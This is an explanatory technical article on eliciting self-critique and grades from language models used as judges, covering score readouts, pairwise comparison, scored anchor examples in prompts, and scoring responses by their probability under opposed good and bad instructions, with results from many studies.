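# Eliciting self-critique and graded judgements from language models through contrastive prompts

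## Critiques, grades and how a grade is read out of a model

In self-critique, a language model identifies flaws in its own text. In self-grading, it also gives the text a numerical score. Both are forms of LLM-as-a-judge, in which a language model evaluates responses in place of a human reader. Developers use these evaluations to decide which answers need a human check and to produce training data that human annotators would otherwise supply. The results depend a good deal on the prompt, and grades are often sharper when the prompt contrasts something good with something bad.

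A *judge* is a language model asked to evaluate a response, either its own or another model's. A *critique* is a written explanation of what is wrong with a response and, often, how to fix it. A *self-grade* is the score a model gives its own response. A *contrastive prompt* is a prompt, or a pair of prompts, that sets a good alternative against a bad one.

*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives a short example of self-critique. PaLM-2-L, a Google model, had to work out how many cents each razor costs when Heather buys two four-razor packs at $4 a pack, with a buy-one-get-one-free offer and a $2 coupon. It counted the price of both packs, subtracted the coupon to get $6, divided by eight razors and answered 75. When the researchers prompted the same model to examine that answer, it pointed out that the second pack was free, so Heather paid $2 for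 eight razors, or 25 cents each, and it ended with the verdict "incorrect". Over repeated attempts at this problem, the model gave the right answer 0.93 times as often as the most common wrong one. Its first answer was therefore close to a coin flip, which makes it less surprising that the model could describe its own error.

A contrastive prompt might also contain two scored solutions to a similar problem about shirts. One leaves the free shirt off the bill and has a score of 9 out of 10, while the other charges for both shirts and has a score of 2. The model reads both, then critiques the razor answer and grades it on the same scale. Early evidence suggests that this general kind of comparison helps. *Self-Contrast* (2024) used 200 grade-school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In 39 cases, the model failed when it evaluated directly but succeeded when it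 contrasted the two solutions. That count leaves out any problems where the reverse happened, so it doesn't give the net gain.

Most of these ideas date from 2022 and 2023. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models estimate the probability that their own answers were true. That year, OpenAI researchers also trained models to criticise summaries, including their own, and Anthropic's Constitutional AI had a model revise its replies according to written principles. In 2023, Self-Refine used one model in a loop to write a draft, comment on it and rewrite it. Models are far more capable now, but the ways of getting a grade out of them are much the same.

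### What a judge takes in and gives out

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different text on different runs.

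The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, use this product as the raw measure of a model's confidence in a response. Such products shrink quickly towards zero, so people usually add logarithms instead. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens:

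log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36 and log-probability −1.02. Adding a token can never raise the log-probability, which makes it awkward to compare a short response with a long one. But log-probabilities are useful because they can be computed even for text the model didn't write. Anyone with access to the probabilities can feed in a finished text and measure how probable it is under different prompts.

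A judge prompt is the text that asks for the evaluation. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), the prompt for rating summaries states the task, gives the criteria, the source article and the summary, and asks for a single digit from 1 to 5. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, started from a vaguer prompt, the standard one for RewardBench 2, a benchmark on which a judge must find the best of four responses. This prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10 and lists generic qualities such as helpfulness, depth and creativity, although creativity is a poor criterion for a maths answer.

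This format needs no changes for self-grading. The response in the prompt is one that the judge wrote earlier, and Kadavath and colleagues noted that a language model typically has no explicit way to tell its own tokens from those a third party supplied.

### Four ways to read out a grade

The obvious method is to have the judge write an integer and use that as the grade. This works in any chat window and the result is easy to interpret, but the grades are coarse. Under greedy decoding, the judge writes its most probable score and the probabilities it assigned to neighbouring scores are discarded, so ties are common. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had judges score each response separately on a scale of 1 to 9, using RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave both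 responses the same score in 17 per cent of pairs, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35 per cent.

A finer scale does not reliably reduce ties. With 99 possible scores, GPT-4o gave tied scores slightly more often, 20 per cent of the time. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses out of 100 but used only about 20 distinct values.

A small example shows what goes missing. Two responses, A and B, go to the same judge, whose probability for the score token falls on 7, 8 and 9:

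| Response | p(7) | p(8) | p(9) | Most probable integer | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 8 | 8.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 8 | 7.7 |

Greedy decoding gives both an 8. Yet the rest of the probability leans upwards for A and downwards for B.

One way to recover that lean is to ask several times and average the integers. With a single draw for each response, A scores higher with probability 0.51, the two tie with probability 0.37, and B scores higher with probability 0.12. With eight draws each, the half-point gap between the averages is about 1.6 times its standard error, so the order is usually right. Lail and Markham tested this with GPT-5.4 on 1,753 items. Averaging eight scores raised accuracy from 71.7 to 81.5 per cent and reduced ties from 20.4 to 4.5 per cent. Their accuracy measure counts a tie as a wrong answer, so part of the gain comes from having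 fewer ties. Eight draws cost about five times as much as one, but the first three gave most of the improvement.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, found that averaging repeated calls made a score more stable but no more accurate. The difference in tasks can explain the apparent conflict with Lail and Markham's result. Their judge had to rank four responses to the same query, and a judge that scores everything two points too low still ranks them correctly once averaging removes the noise. The essay graders had to match the human score itself, and averaging does not correct consistent harshness. Two of those graders correlated equally well with the human scores but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays.

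Sampling is also an expensive way to estimate something that the model has already computed. Where the token probabilities are available, a single pass gives the expected score directly:

E[s] = Σ s · p(s)

For A this is 7 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.3 = 8.2, and for B it is 7 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.1 = 7.7. The probabilities have to sum to one over the allowed scores, so one first divides each by the total probability on the score tokens. This changes the result very little if that total is already close to one. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, the five digits always had at least 0.9997 of the probability.

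Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, prove the general version of the example, that two distributions can share one discrete score and still have different expected scores. The extra detail in the expected score seems to be informative. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the mean of the score distribution with its most probable value across four judges and two benchmarks, and the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When judges scored responses one at a time, without reasoning first, using the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0 to 88.0 per cent for GPT-4o and from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

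Taking the mean of a judge's score distribution works less well when the judge reasons in writing first. When GPT-4o explained itself before scoring single responses, the average standard deviation of its score distribution fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. The explanation commits the judge to one line of argument, so the mean lands close to the most probable score. When the judges assigned scores and the researchers took the mean, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. This is a problem for self-critique, where the written critique is half the purpose. One could ask for the critique and the grade in separate calls, but then the grade would no longer draw on the critique. The models tested were from 2023 and 2024, and the result may not hold for current models that reason at length by default.

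The last readout drops the scale altogether. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a question and a proposed answer, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and took the probability of "(A)" as the grade, which they called P(True). Xie, Liu and Yao use a shorter prompt, "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No.", and normalise:

grade = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If "Yes" has probability 0.6, "No" has 0.2 and other tokens share the rest, the grade is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Keeping only the word that the model writes loses most of this information; Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, call the sampled verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the probability. The format suits questions that have a right answer. "Correct" means little for an essay, but a rubric (a list of written criteria) can turn a judgement of quality into a series of yes-or-no questions.

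Reading the probability does not guarantee a better grade. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had small models decide whether answers to science questions met given criteria, and measured agreement with GPT-4o's labels on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.443 with written verdicts and 0.449 with Yes/No probabilities. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, reached 0.835 on the same model. At 8 billion parameters, the three scores were 0.609, 0.756 and 0.864. The comparison somewhat favours the probe because it was trained on GPT-4o's labels. Still, the small network evidently contained much relevant information that did not reach its output token.

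Gulati and Wunder found a similar gap on maths problems with models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. If a reviewer could check only the 5 per cent of answers with the lowest grades, a probe caught 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the Yes/No probability did. But a probe needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, and theirs was less accurate on a different dataset, so it is more useful for measuring what the four readouts miss than for replacing them.

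### Choosing between two responses

All of these grades come from pointwise judging, in which the judge scores one response alone. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two responses to the same request and chooses the better one, and it can often separate responses that receive equal grades. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* compared the two methods on 7,000 pairs, with GPT-5 as the judge. In 3,662 of those pairs, the separate scores tied although one response was better by the study's reference standard. When GPT-5 compared the responses directly, it named a winner in 97.9 per cent of these cases, and its accuracy on them was 78.5 per cent.

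Weaker judges may not benefit from pairwise comparison. On RewardBench, GPT-4o improved from 88.0 per cent with pointwise scores to 90.5 with direct choices, while Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 79.3 to 74.2 at best. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparison is harder for the judge because it has to use a longer context. The two methods also test somewhat different abilities, since a pointwise score requires a sense of absolute quality as well as the ability to tell two texts apart. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark built from multi-turn conversations, ranked judges by both methods. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.809, so they broadly agreed, but many judges changed places.

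To place many responses on one scale from pairwise choices, researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each response a strength r and sets

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Equal strengths give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every strength leaves the probabilities unchanged. Some texts, including *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), write the same probability as exp(r_a) / (exp(r_a) + exp(r_b)); dividing top and bottom by exp(r_a) gives the form above. Reward models, which supply the training signal when developers tune a chat model on human preferences, also use this formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a version in which training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the preferred response beats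 the rejected one, which widens the gap between their scores.

The formula can also be inverted to turn a judge's probability P into a difference in strength: r_a − r_b = log(P / (1 − P)). However, many judges favour a response for its position in the prompt. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.8 to response a when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. Response b then gets 0.4 when it comes first, so the two first-place probabilities add up to 1.2 instead of 1. *Who can we trust?* (2026) treats this as a logical inconsistency that makes raw probabilities risky inputs for the model. The usual remedy is to run both orders and average the probabilities for a, which here gives 0.7 and a difference in strength of 0.85.

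Converting grades out of ten to Bradley–Terry strengths requires fitting to data, because one point on a judge's scale may not equal one unit of r. Putting the expected scores 8.2 and 7.7 straight into the formula gives 0.62, but this assumes that the units match. A single number per response also cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Judges do produce cycles, as well as inconsistent ties (A equals B and B equals C, yet A beats C). In *TrustJudge*, Llama-3.1-70B contradicted itself in one of these two ways in 15.22 per cent of the small sets of responses that the researchers checked. Most of these contradictions came from ties. The model's pointwise scores also conflicted with its own pairwise choices in 23.32 per cent of pairs. Using expected scores on a finer scale reduced these conflicts to 14.89 per cent, and using probabilities to settle ties and combine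 the two presentation orders reduced the cycles and inconsistent ties to 4.40 per cent.

### Grading, criticising and revising

The razor example combined several abilities. A judge can reach the verdict "incorrect" for a bad reason, and a sound critique can still fail to produce a better answer. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains two of these abilities in separate stages. The first teaches the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the second teaches it to give feedback that leads to a successful revision. The researchers sampled 600 critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and found that the critic had correctly judged the original answer in 96.2 per cent of them. It had misjudged the answer in the rest, so a correct revision does not guarantee that the grade was correct.

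*ToolRM* (2025) varies the critic while keeping the reviser fixed. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote function calls (structured requests to outside software) and then revised them using a critique. Accuracy was 9.4 points higher with a general-purpose model as critic than with no critic, and 11.4 points higher with a critic that the researchers had trained for the job. The extra two points therefore come from better criticism alone. However, the critic was a separate model, whereas a model that criticises itself has to produce both the critique and the revision.

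### Two forms of contrast

A prompt can create contrast through responses or instructions. With responses, the judge sees good and bad examples, or two rival answers, in a single prompt. Lail and Markham added a good answer, a bad answer or both, each already scored and written for a different query. Kadavath and colleagues tried a looser version, showing the model five of its own sampled answers, unlabelled, before it judged one of them. This clearly improved self-evaluation on short-answer questions but helped less with long solutions and code. In all these cases the model states a grade or a choice, and any of the readouts above can be used.

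One can grade a response by comparing its probability under two opposed instructions. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, used one instruction that tells the model to follow strict ethical guidelines and another that allows it to produce anything, regardless of morals. The grade is calculated rather than written by the model, and equals the log-probability of the response under the first instruction minus its log-probability under the second. If a reply has a log-probability of −40 under the first instruction and −43 under the second, the difference is 3, so the reply is about 20 times more probable under the first. Both log-probabilities are summed over the same tokens, so the subtraction removes much of the problem with length. The method needs a model that reveals its probabilities for text it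 did not just write. Liu and colleagues used Llama 2, whose weights anyone can download.

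## Showing the judge scored examples of good and bad responses

A judge that scores one response at a time has little to compare it with beyond a scale and perhaps a list of qualities. It often has no *reference*, meaning a known good answer to the same request. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) studied grades given under these conditions. They took 5,000 prompts from a public preference dataset, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and had 12 judge models score every response ten times.

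The scores changed from run to run. The most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and the least consistent did so 40 to 50 per cent of the time. The scores also bunched near the top. Preferred responses often averaged above 8 out of 10, and rejected responses were only slightly lower. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained specifically for judging, gave rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues think judges are generous because most responses look strong in isolation. The two problems make each other worse because when a good and a bad response are less than a point apart, a one-point change in either score can reverse their order.

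Bunching also produces ties. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1 per cent of pairs, tied the two in 42.5 per cent and scored the other response higher in 7.4 per cent. On a 1–10 scale, ties fell to 27.1 per cent but reversals rose to 11.7 per cent. All 12 judges followed this pattern. With more points on the scale, they chose between responses more often, and some of those choices disagreed with the preference labels, which came from GPT-4.

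The alternative readouts from the previous section recover some of the accuracy lost by relying on the written score. Across ten benchmarks of response pairs, using the expected score instead of the written one raised average accuracy from 74 to 80 per cent for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, and from 76 to 80 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. It lowered accuracy from 74 to 64 per cent for Qwen3 14B, but the probability of "yes" and a probe on that model's activations each reached 78 per cent.

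Those gains are all in how well the judge orders responses. Girrbach and colleagues found that the expected score correlated with reference ratings of single responses about as well as the written score did (0.59 for both with Phi-4), while the probability of "yes" correlated less well, at 0.52. A finer readout can reveal that the judge slightly prefers A to B, but it doesn't show the judge what kind of response deserves a 7. One can shift or stretch the scores afterwards, but working out how far requires some responses whose proper scores are known. Anchors are responses of this kind, included in the prompt.

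### Building a prompt with anchors

An *anchor* is a scored example response placed in the judge's prompt to define the scoring scale. Building an anchored prompt takes four steps.

The first step is to choose the examples, which can answer the same request as the response under evaluation or a different one. It helps if people agree on their quality. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) favoured examples on which human raters largely agreed and whose average rating was close to a point on the scale.

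The examples then need scores. Human scores bring in an outside standard, while scores from the judge itself can only keep it consistent with its own. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) uses human scores for the outside judge that checks a model's self-grades. It shows the judge other responses to the same prompt, scored by humans for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness.

The examples and scores then go into the prompt, before the response to be graded. Finally, the prompt asks for a grade on the same scale. A skeleton with one bad and one good anchor might look like this, with braces where a program inserts text:

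```
Rate the solution from 1 to 10 for sound reasoning
and a correct answer.

Example problem: Shirts cost $12, buy one, get one free.
You take two. What does each shirt cost?

Example solution, score 2:
Two shirts cost $24, so each one costs $12.

Example solution, score 9:
The second shirt is free, so two cost $12, or $6 each.

Problem: {problem}
Solution to grade: {solution}

Describe any error, then give a score from 1 to 10.
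```

The last slot in the prompt can hold the judge's own solution, so that the judge grades its own work. However, most of the evidence on scored examples comes from judges grading responses they did not write.

### Anchors for picking the best of four

Lail and Markham tested anchors on the same 1,753 RewardBench 2 items they had used to test averaging. As in that test, GPT-5.4 scored the four responses to each query separately, and a tie for first place counted as wrong.

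For each item, they drew another item at random from the same category, such as maths or safety. They had GPT-5.4 score one of its responses once, then put the response and score into the prompt for all four candidates as an anchor. Anchors were either good (a correct response to the other query) or bad (an incorrect one). They also tried using both together, and using an anchor from a different category. In another variant, they used no anchor and added one sentence about what matters in the item's category.

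| Addition to the prompt | Accuracy with one score (%) | Accuracy with eight scores averaged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7 | 81.5 |
| Good anchor | 72.4 | 81.0 |
| Bad anchor | 73.8 | 81.7 |
| Good and bad anchors | 72.8 | 81.5 |
| Anchor from another category | 72.4 | 81.7 |
| One-sentence criterion | 74.7 | 83.6 |

With one score per response, every anchor helped a little. The good anchor's advantage was about 12 items, and the bad anchor's about 36. Since the baseline has a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±2.1 points, I would not read much into the ranking of the anchors. Lail and Markham suggest that a judge may find it easier to distinguish a response from a known bad one than to match it to a known good one. But showing both did no better than showing the bad one alone, which counts against the idea that the improvement comes from the contrast itself. An anchor from an unrelated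 category did as well as a good one from the right category, so the examples probably taught the judge little about what makes an answer good in a particular category, such as maths.

Averaging eight scores made the anchors redundant. The bad anchor's lead shrank to 0.2 points, and the good anchor did half a point worse than no anchor. A plausible reason is that all four candidates shared the same anchor, and making the judge stricter with all of them by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. An anchor can help only by affecting the candidates differently or by making the scores less noisy, and averaging already reduces the noise.

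The judge's own model scored each anchor in a single call, so the score added no outside opinion and was as noisy as any other grade. Judges score rejected responses generously, so some "bad" anchors may have entered the prompt with a score of 7. The candidates came from the benchmark, so GPT-5.4 was not grading its own work, and the experiment can't show whether anchors help a model that is grading its own work.

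The criterion was more useful than any anchor. For maths, it was an instruction to focus on whether the reasoning was valid, the steps correct and the final answer accurate, and it raised GPT-5.4's single-score accuracy from 61.2 to 73.2 per cent. Unlike the anchors, the criteria still added about two points overall after averaging. Lail and Markham found that the criteria reduced ties from 4.5 to 3.2 per cent but left the spread of repeated scores almost unchanged, so the criteria seem to have helped the judge distinguish between responses, not merely score more consistently.

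A sensible criterion can still make a judge less accurate. With eight scores averaged, the maths sentence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on maths from 74.9 to 79.2 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 89.0 to 75.3. Sonnet's overall accuracy rose slightly, from 82.7 to 83.4 per cent, so anyone who looked only at the total would have missed the drop in maths.

Combining the techniques did not help either. Adding a bad anchor to the criterion lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 83.6 to 82.6 per cent, which is within the noise. It lowered the accuracy of the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini from 81.5 to 79.2 per cent, the same as with averaging alone.

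Averaging helped cheap models most. Averaging eight scores raised GPT-5.4 mini from 64.8 to 79.2 per cent and the still smaller nano from 52.3 to 71.4. It helped even at temperature zero, which is supposed to produce greedy decoding, because repeated calls still returned different scores. In that setting, GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5 to 77.1 per cent. Lail and Markham attribute the differing scores to small rounding differences in the hardware. They ran every model with extended reasoning switched off, and note that reasoning may itself reduce noise and so provide some of the same benefit as averaging.

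### Anchors for matching human scores

Anchors had a much larger effect in a study of interview grading. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (Huynh, Guerin and Callwood, 2026) used 1,001 transcribed answers from applicants to university healthcare courses. Each applicant described how they would handle a scenario, such as consoling a grieving friend. Human assessors had scored the answers from 1 to 7 on nine soft-skill criteria, and the judge had to reproduce those scores. The applicants had already passed a first screening, and 85 per cent of the human scores were 4, 5 or 6.

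Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a standard measure in automated grading. If O is the share of answers that the human scored i and the judge scored j, and E is the share one would expect if the two sets of scores were unrelated, then

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O_ij / Σ (i − j)² E_ij

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the differences are squared, an error of three points counts nine times as much as an error of one. Scoring too generously also lowers κ. Suppose the human scores have a standard deviation of one point, roughly as they do here, and a judge ranks every applicant perfectly but scores each one a point too high. The top sum is then 1 and the bottom sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so κ is only 0.67.

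The judge in the main comparison was Llama 3.1 405B, and it did tend to score too high. The researchers took low, medium and high examples from the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the human scores and tried 24 configurations on the question about the grieving friend. These are the most telling ones:

| Examples in the prompt | Agreement (κ) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.215 | 1.44 |
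| One low | 0.278 | 1.25 |
| One high | 0.257 | 1.22 |
| Two low | 0.316 | 1.24 |
| One low, one high | 0.311 | 1.23 |
| Three low | 0.329 | 1.18 |
| Three medium | 0.299 | 1.17 |
| Three high | 0.280 | 1.27 |
| Low, medium and high | 0.363 | 1.17 |
| Four low | 0.274 | 1.23 |
| Four high | 0.212 | 1.45 |
| Two low, one medium, one high | 0.329 | 1.16 |

Showing the judge one example of each level gave the best agreement, and showing it three examples from one extreme did worse. Huynh and colleagues explain that high examples reinforced the judge's tendency to score too high, while low examples gave it no reference for the top of the scale. With four or more examples, agreement fell again, and the judge's scores moved towards the score of the last example.

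Still, most of the improvement came from having examples at all. Three low-scoring examples produced a gain of 0.114, compared with 0.148 for the balanced set. Simply contrasting good and bad gave no extra benefit, since one low and one high example did no better than two low ones. Only the balanced set had one example at each of three levels. It was also the best of 24 configurations tested on a single question, so some of its lead may be luck.

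The resulting grades were not good, either. Giving every applicant the average human score would produce a mean squared error of about 1.0 on this question, lower than that of any prompt in the table, although κ would be zero because the scores would not distinguish between applicants. κ rose more, to 0.533, when one model call cleaned up the transcript and nine separate calls each scored one criterion, with low, medium and high examples chosen for that criterion.

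In that improved set-up, scored examples still mattered, and they mattered more than a detailed description of each score. Huynh and colleagues applied it to two sets of school essays with Llama 4 Maverick, a newer model. When they removed the few scored example essays, agreement fell from 0.638 to 0.508 on one set and from 0.663 to 0.503 on the other. When they instead replaced the detailed rubric with a generic one, agreement fell less, to 0.561 and 0.543.

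### Why the two studies might disagree

Neither study tests an explanation for the difference, so this one is inference. The interview judge had to learn an unfamiliar scale. Examples with human scores show that these assessors gave almost everyone a 4, 5 or 6, and what kind of answer they thought deserved a 4. A general instruction to score from 1 to 7 includes none of that information. GPT-5.4, by contrast, was using its own generic quality scale and had scored its anchors itself, so they contained no information about anyone else's standards.

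The measures also differ. If a judge becomes uniformly less generous, its κ rises a lot, but it gets no better at picking the best of four responses. Model strength could be a third factor, since Llama 3.1 405B dates from 2024 and GPT-5.4 from 2026, but the essay results suggest that it doesn't fully explain the difference.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff offer some support for the idea about unfamiliar scales. They had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate how positive or how toxic a sentence was, and measured agreement with human annotators using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. For sentiment, alpha stayed between 0.963 and 0.964 whether the prompt contained a bare instruction or long guidance with many examples. For toxicity, on which the human annotators agreed less with each other, alpha rose from 0.910 with the bare instruction to 0.916 with more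 instructions and three examples, and to 0.941 with the longest prompt.

Most of that rise came from one scale, which ran from −3 to 3. Judges over-rated toxicity on it, probably because they read zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. Longer prompts corrected this. The longest prompt also described every point on the scale and set out a reasoning procedure, so the improvement can't be credited to the examples alone. Still, the results suggest that examples help when the judge would otherwise misunderstand the numbers, and that current models often understand them without examples.

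Detailed prompts can also change a judge's behaviour without making it more accurate. In a separate test, the same ten models decided whether answers to 600 hard exam questions matched the correct answer. With the bare prompt, 81.3 per cent of their mistakes were wrong answers marked as correct. With the longest prompt, that share fell to 52.4 per cent, while overall accuracy barely changed. This shift towards strictness may matter more than overall accuracy to anyone using a judge to catch errors.

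### Which examples, and in what order

When Huynh and colleagues showed the judge the three interview answers most similar to the one being graded, agreement was 0.292, compared with 0.363 for the fixed set of low, medium and high examples. Most applicants had scored well, so the three retrieved answers usually had similar scores and gave the judge little sense of the range. Keeping the low, medium and high examples but replacing one of them with a similar answer from the same level gave an agreement of 0.329, between the two.

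*Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in school-leaving exams. The judge guessed the grade of each example essay, then saw the correct grade before moving on to the next. Examples chosen for similarity often misled it, because a very good or very bad essay shifted later grades towards its own. Using a fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed essay prevented this. Both studies therefore favour examples that cover a range of quality over examples chosen for similarity.

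"Anchor" can mean a scored example shown to the judge, but in pairwise judging it often means a fixed opponent against which a benchmark compares every model. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tested 22 such opponents and found that the best and worst models were poor choices, although benchmarks commonly use them. If nearly every model loses to the opponent, the results provide little information about which of the losers is better. This isn't a reason to avoid very good or very bad scored examples, because the judge uses them to locate the ends of the scale, not as opponents. It does suggest why a middle example is useful. If the judge has seen only a 2 and a 9, it has no example from the range between them, where most responses fall and scoring is hardest.

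The order of the examples matters too, as the drift towards the last score in the interview study suggests. A similar effect appears outside grading. *SMMILE* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions with images, tested nine models after showing them a few worked examples. Accuracy was up to 71 percentage points higher when the last example had the same answer as the question, as would happen if the models partly copied that answer. If a judge's examples run from low to high scores, a high score comes last, where it has the most influence, and this could make an already generous judge more generous.

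Order can bias a judge even when the prompt contains no examples. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) points out that a judge with a rubric is in effect answering a multiple-choice question whose options are the score descriptions. Across six judges and four datasets, a description's position in the list affected how often the judge chose it, and the direction of the bias depended on the model. The order of the criteria had a separate effect. The paper revealed the bias by repeating each evaluation with the descriptions rearranged, so that every score appeared equally often in every position.

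The same rotation could be applied to anchors by grading the response several times, changing which example comes last, and averaging the scores. This can even out the effect of the order, which averaging over an identical prompt can't do. But it costs more, because each new order of the examples needs its own call, whereas Lail and Markham got all eight scores for a response from one call and paid for the prompt only once.

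### Anchors that a model writes itself

Human-scored examples are often unavailable, particularly for a new criterion. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a system that looks at how a model's responses change during training and proposes plain-language descriptions of what the training rewards, such as "increase response length and verbosity". Obj-Disco then has to score many responses against each new description, for which no rubric or examples exist.

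Obj-Disco gives a model the criterion and a real query from the dataset, and the model writes three example responses: a poor one meant to score 2 or 3, an average one meant to score 5 or 6, and an excellent one meant to score 8 or 9. The model is instructed to make the differences in quality obvious. Another call turns the criterion and the three responses into a rubric with five bands, from 1–2 up to 9–10. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, then receives the rubric and the examples, compares the new response with them in writing, and gives a score from 1 to 10.

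Obj-Disco reverses the usual order by starting with a score and prompting for a response to match, whereas Lail and Markham gave the judge a response to score. This avoids one problem with generous judges, since a model that would give a mediocre answer an 8 can still write a deliberately bad one when told to. It also guarantees a spread of scores, which real responses may not provide.

Chen and colleagues had fifteen participants make 400 judgements using the same criterion, rubric and examples as the model. The participants' scores agreed moderately with the model's, with a correlation of 0.497. This result reflects the combined use of the rubric and examples. It also can't show whether the examples were scored correctly, because the participants and the model used the same ones.

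A response that a model makes bad on purpose may be crudely bad, with an obvious error or no detail at all, whereas real failures are often fluent and nearly right. If the example scored 2 is this crude, almost every real response will look much better than it, and the scores may bunch at the top again. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had models write reference answers worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points to go with existing answers worth 5, and then review the new answers. This review can catch an answer that misses its intended level. But if the same model writes, reviews and judges, all three steps share its idea of what a 2 is, and only scores from an outside source can correct that idea.

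## Scoring a response by its probability under two opposed instructions

Direct Large Model Alignment (DLMA), a method from Liu and colleagues, grades a response using its probabilities under two opposed instructions, so it needs no rating scale or anchors. The researchers then use the grade to train the model.

The model first writes two responses to the same request q, a₁ under a good instruction and a₂ under a bad one. The paper's running example pairs strict ethical guidelines with freedom from any morals. The main experiments used shorter instructions, placed next to the assistant's name, for either a "law-abiding, ethical, inoffensive response" or an "illegal, unethical, toxic response". This wording came from RLCD, a 2023 method that trains on such pairs without scoring them. Much longer instructions had similar effects.

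The model then reads each finished response under both instructions, which gives four log-probabilities. The *likelihood-ratio score* for the pair is

R = log [p(a₁ | good, q) / p(a₁ | bad, q)] − log [p(a₂ | good, q) / p(a₂ | bad, q)]

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Response | Log-probability under good instruction | Log-probability under bad instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
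| a₁ | −40 | −52 | 12 |
| a₂ | −45 | −38 | −7 |

So R = 12 − (−7) = 19, and a positive score favours a₁. A stock phrase that is equally probable under both instructions adds the same amount to both columns, so it doesn't affect R.

### What the score measures

Suppose someone finds a response a and knows only that one of the two instructions produced it. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that it was the good one:

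log [P(good | a, q) / P(bad | a, q)] = log [p(a | good, q) / p(a | bad, q)] + log [P(good) / P(bad)]

If the two instructions were equally likely beforehand, the last term is zero and the log-odds equal the difference in the table. The difference of 12 for a₁ means odds of about 163,000 to 1 that the good instruction produced it, and the −7 for a₂ means odds of about 1,100 to 1 that the bad instruction did.

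R compares the case where the good instruction produced a₁ and the bad one a₂ with the case where it was the other way round. The pair has probability p(a₁ | good, q) × p(a₂ | bad, q) in the first case and p(a₁ | bad, q) × p(a₂ | good, q) in the second, and R is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. An R of 19 means odds of about 180 million to 1 in favour of the first case. This is a likelihood-ratio test, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), no other test with the same rate of false alarms does better. DLMA also samples its responses directly from the model's probabilities, so the formula uses the probabilities that produced the text rather than estimates.

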